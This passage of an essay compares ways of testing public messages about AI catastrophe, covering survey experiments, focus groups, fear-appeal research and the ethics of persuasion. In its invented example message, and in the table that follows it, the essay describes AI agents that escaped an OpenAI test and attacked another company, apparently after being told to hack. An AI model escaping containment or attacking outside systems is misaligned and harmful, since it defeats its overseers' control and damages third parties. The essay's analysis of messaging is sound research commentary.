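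Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a rating. The post doesn't break the signatures down by harm, so it is unclear whether people who read about extinction signed less often. Participants reportedly became more concerned about extinction after reading about AI in warfare than after reading about extinction itself. If that holds up, one explanation is that people can picture how a war would kill them but not how AI would cause extinction. An interviewer using the mental-models approach looks for that kind of missing link.

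In a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab said it wanted to find messages that make people more likely to sign a petition or join a campaign group. It listed the risk that messages that work in a survey may fail outside it. It did not plan to measure whether people understood AI better.

Some researchers have varied the tone of a message while keeping its subject the same. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, reports an experiment from her master's degree at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or a control group. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Nine per cent of its readers gave extinction the highest risk rating, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Its readers were also the most likely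 to support a six-month pause in AI development.

All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Readers found the frightening article less credible. Johanna advises caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article per tone, so some other feature of the articles could explain the differences.

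Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Switzerland, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms, a concern among critics of extinction warnings. In three online experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about bias or job losses, which worried them more throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe distracts individual readers from present harms, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it leaves open whether funders, regulators and other institutions get distracted.

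A survey at Harvard in March 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell informing from persuading. The audience heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and then heard a moderator put objections to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 per cent. The gap between the audience and the researchers partly reflects who goes to such a talk, and the Harvard question also asked people to assume that nobody interfered with AI companies.

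Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. People also became more confident in their answers, which Kestin, the moderator, and Soares interpret as a sign that they had updated their beliefs. But a good persuader would also leave newcomers more worried and more certain. A few questions about the objections raised that evening would have helped to show whether the event had informed people or only persuaded them. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced.

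The newest tests are the most openly aimed at persuasion. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups that a message-testing firm ran in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each sentence. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which did fairly well with liberals and badly with conservatives. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard. Many were horrified, and catastrophe stopped sounding like scaremongering to them. The firm also made other changes to the script, including an admission that the subject sounds like Hollywood, so the story may not fully explain the different reaction.

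Participants in the July groups supported all six policies in the script, including incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates of these laws may therefore not need to frighten people.

Earlier tests were smaller or simpler. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, showed short explainers to 100 people and counted greater concern and support for regulation as success. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* questioned Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw the same material, and had no comparison group. None of these studies reports whether people could explain afterwards how an AI catastrophe would happen.

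### One message, two scores

An invented message shows how much the choice of measure matters:

> In July, hundreds of AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked another company. OpenAI took nine days to work out that the agents were its own. The next ones will be smarter than us, and nobody will be able to stop them. Tell your state senator to cap AI now.

Suppose that 100 Californians read it and another 100 read a text about something else. All the results are invented too.

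| Measure | Aim it belongs to | Unrelated text | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average worry about AI, from 1 to 7 | Raising concern | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Name AI among the country's three biggest problems | Raising concern | 10% | 24% |
| Support the cap | Raising concern | 50% | 66% |
| Know that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack | Informing | 10% | 8% |
| Know that experts disagree about whether people could stop a more capable system | Informing | 40% | 21% |
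| Can say what the cap would limit | Informing | 15% | 16% |
| Make a choice that fits their own aims and beliefs | Informing | 70% | 61% |

The message raised worry, salience and support, which would please a campaigner, but a team that wanted to inform people would reject it. Although its first two sentences are accurate, readers learned nothing about what the agents had been asked to do or what the cap would limit. Fewer of them knew that experts disagree, because the message presents a forecast as a fact. Some of the new supporters also told the researchers that they thought the danger was remote and the cap expensive.

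The campaigner also has a reason to care about the bottom half of the table. If an opponent mentions that OpenAI had told the agents to hack, 92 of the 100 readers will discover that the campaign left this out.

A plain page that explained the break-in, the cap and the experts' disagreement could raise every score in the bottom half while leaving worry at 4.0. A campaigner who tested only for concern would drop the page, even if its readers made better decisions.

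### Alarm without anything to do

Health researchers have studied *fear appeals*, messages that frighten people in order to change what they do, for some seventy years. In Kim Witte's 1992 model, a standard account, a person first judges how serious the threat is and whether it could happen to her. If it worries her, she asks whether anything would work against it and whether she could do it. If she thinks both are true, she tries to control the danger. Otherwise she tries to control her fear, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

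Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on fear appeals in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, which would put about 61 per cent of people who got the frightening message above the average person who didn't. Fear appeals worked better when they told people what to do. They did not find conditions under which fear reliably backfired, so the common claim that scaring people makes them do less is too strong. An alarming message with no remedy seems more likely to lose its effect than to backfire.

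Most of that research concerned things like smoking and vaccination, where a frightened person can protect herself. With AI catastrophe she can only join others in pressing for a policy, and her own part in that is tiny. So she has to believe that the policy would work and that enough other people will want it. In line with this, people's support for regulation in Johanna's experiment depended partly on how effective they thought it would be. Experts dispute whether a cap or an audit would work, so a campaigner can't just assert the answer. She needs much of the same material as a team that wants to inform.

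Climate campaigners have debated this question for longer. In *Wages of Fear*, McQueen (2018) defends frightening messages about climate change and thinks their critics overlook the dangers of hopeful ones. Researchers writing on the website Resilience tested several climate messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries and found that a "doom and gloom" message was highly effective at getting people to share information. Sharing can help get a subject into the news, but it takes little effort.

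### Is it fair to persuade?

Advocates of raising concern object that careful neutrality helps whoever already has the most influence. According to the forum post on extinction messages, there is a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and there are 3,570 registered federal lobbyists on AI. In Britain, according to the post, AI companies and their allies held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings and outnumbered all other voices by almost nine to one. On this view, giving citizens a balanced leaflet doesn't balance the debate, because the companies go on persuading legislators in private. The industry is not entirely on one side, though, since Anthropic gave $20 million to a group opposing the $125 million fund, according to the same post.

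Some critics think that raising concern about extinction helps the AI developers it is meant to restrain. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. But Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that such talk was drawing attention away from present harms, at least up to 2024.

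Advocates also say that time is short. Wilson calls public outreach the most urgent cause in AI safety because he expects very capable systems soon. A full mental-models study is slow, and a legislature could vote on a cap before the interviews were finished. Even Social Change Lab's more modest project had a six-month plan. This is a good reason to use quicker methods, such as testing a draft on a dozen readers, but a much weaker reason to leave out facts, since a sentence about what the cap would limit takes no longer to write than a frightening one.

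The critics' best arguments are about consent. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn it against AI. The company has a stake in AI's popularity, but its objection is a serious one for the strategy Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, in which campaigns begin with jobs and children and build towards rules that also guard against catastrophe. A mother might sign a petition about chatbots and later find that the campaign counted her as a supporter of emergency shutdown powers.

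Trippenbach and colleagues can reply that independent audits and pre-release testing would protect the mother's child as well as everyone else, and that they want campaigns to make this connection deliberately. They also concede that the strategy may get no further than age limits for chatbots. Their reply works if the campaign tells the mother about the connection before she signs. A campaigner could check by considering whether the mother would still be content if she knew why the leaflet began with children.

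A reader who thinks a catastrophe would be less bad than an advocate does might do better to oppose a policy that the advocate expects to do more good than harm. The advocate may see persuading the public as a favour, but persuading this reader replaces her values with the advocate's. If the advocate has the facts wrong too, everyone the advocate persuades is wrong in the same direction, and they may not listen to the next warning.

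The other side can also use persuasion. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. If both sides choose messages only by what moves people, the side with more money can test more messages and show them to more people. The advocates' own lobbying figures suggest that the companies have more money, which gives campaigners a reason to prefer competing on evidence.

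Campaigners could meet most of these objections and still argue for a policy by checking whether the people they persuade still support it after hearing the other side's case. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, did something similar by pairing most policy options with the strongest objection to them. It still found that voters preferred compulsory safeguards to no regulation or a ban. A team testing a message could go further by giving its new supporters the best opposing argument a month later and asking whether they would sign again. If most would, the message has probably done more than frighten them.
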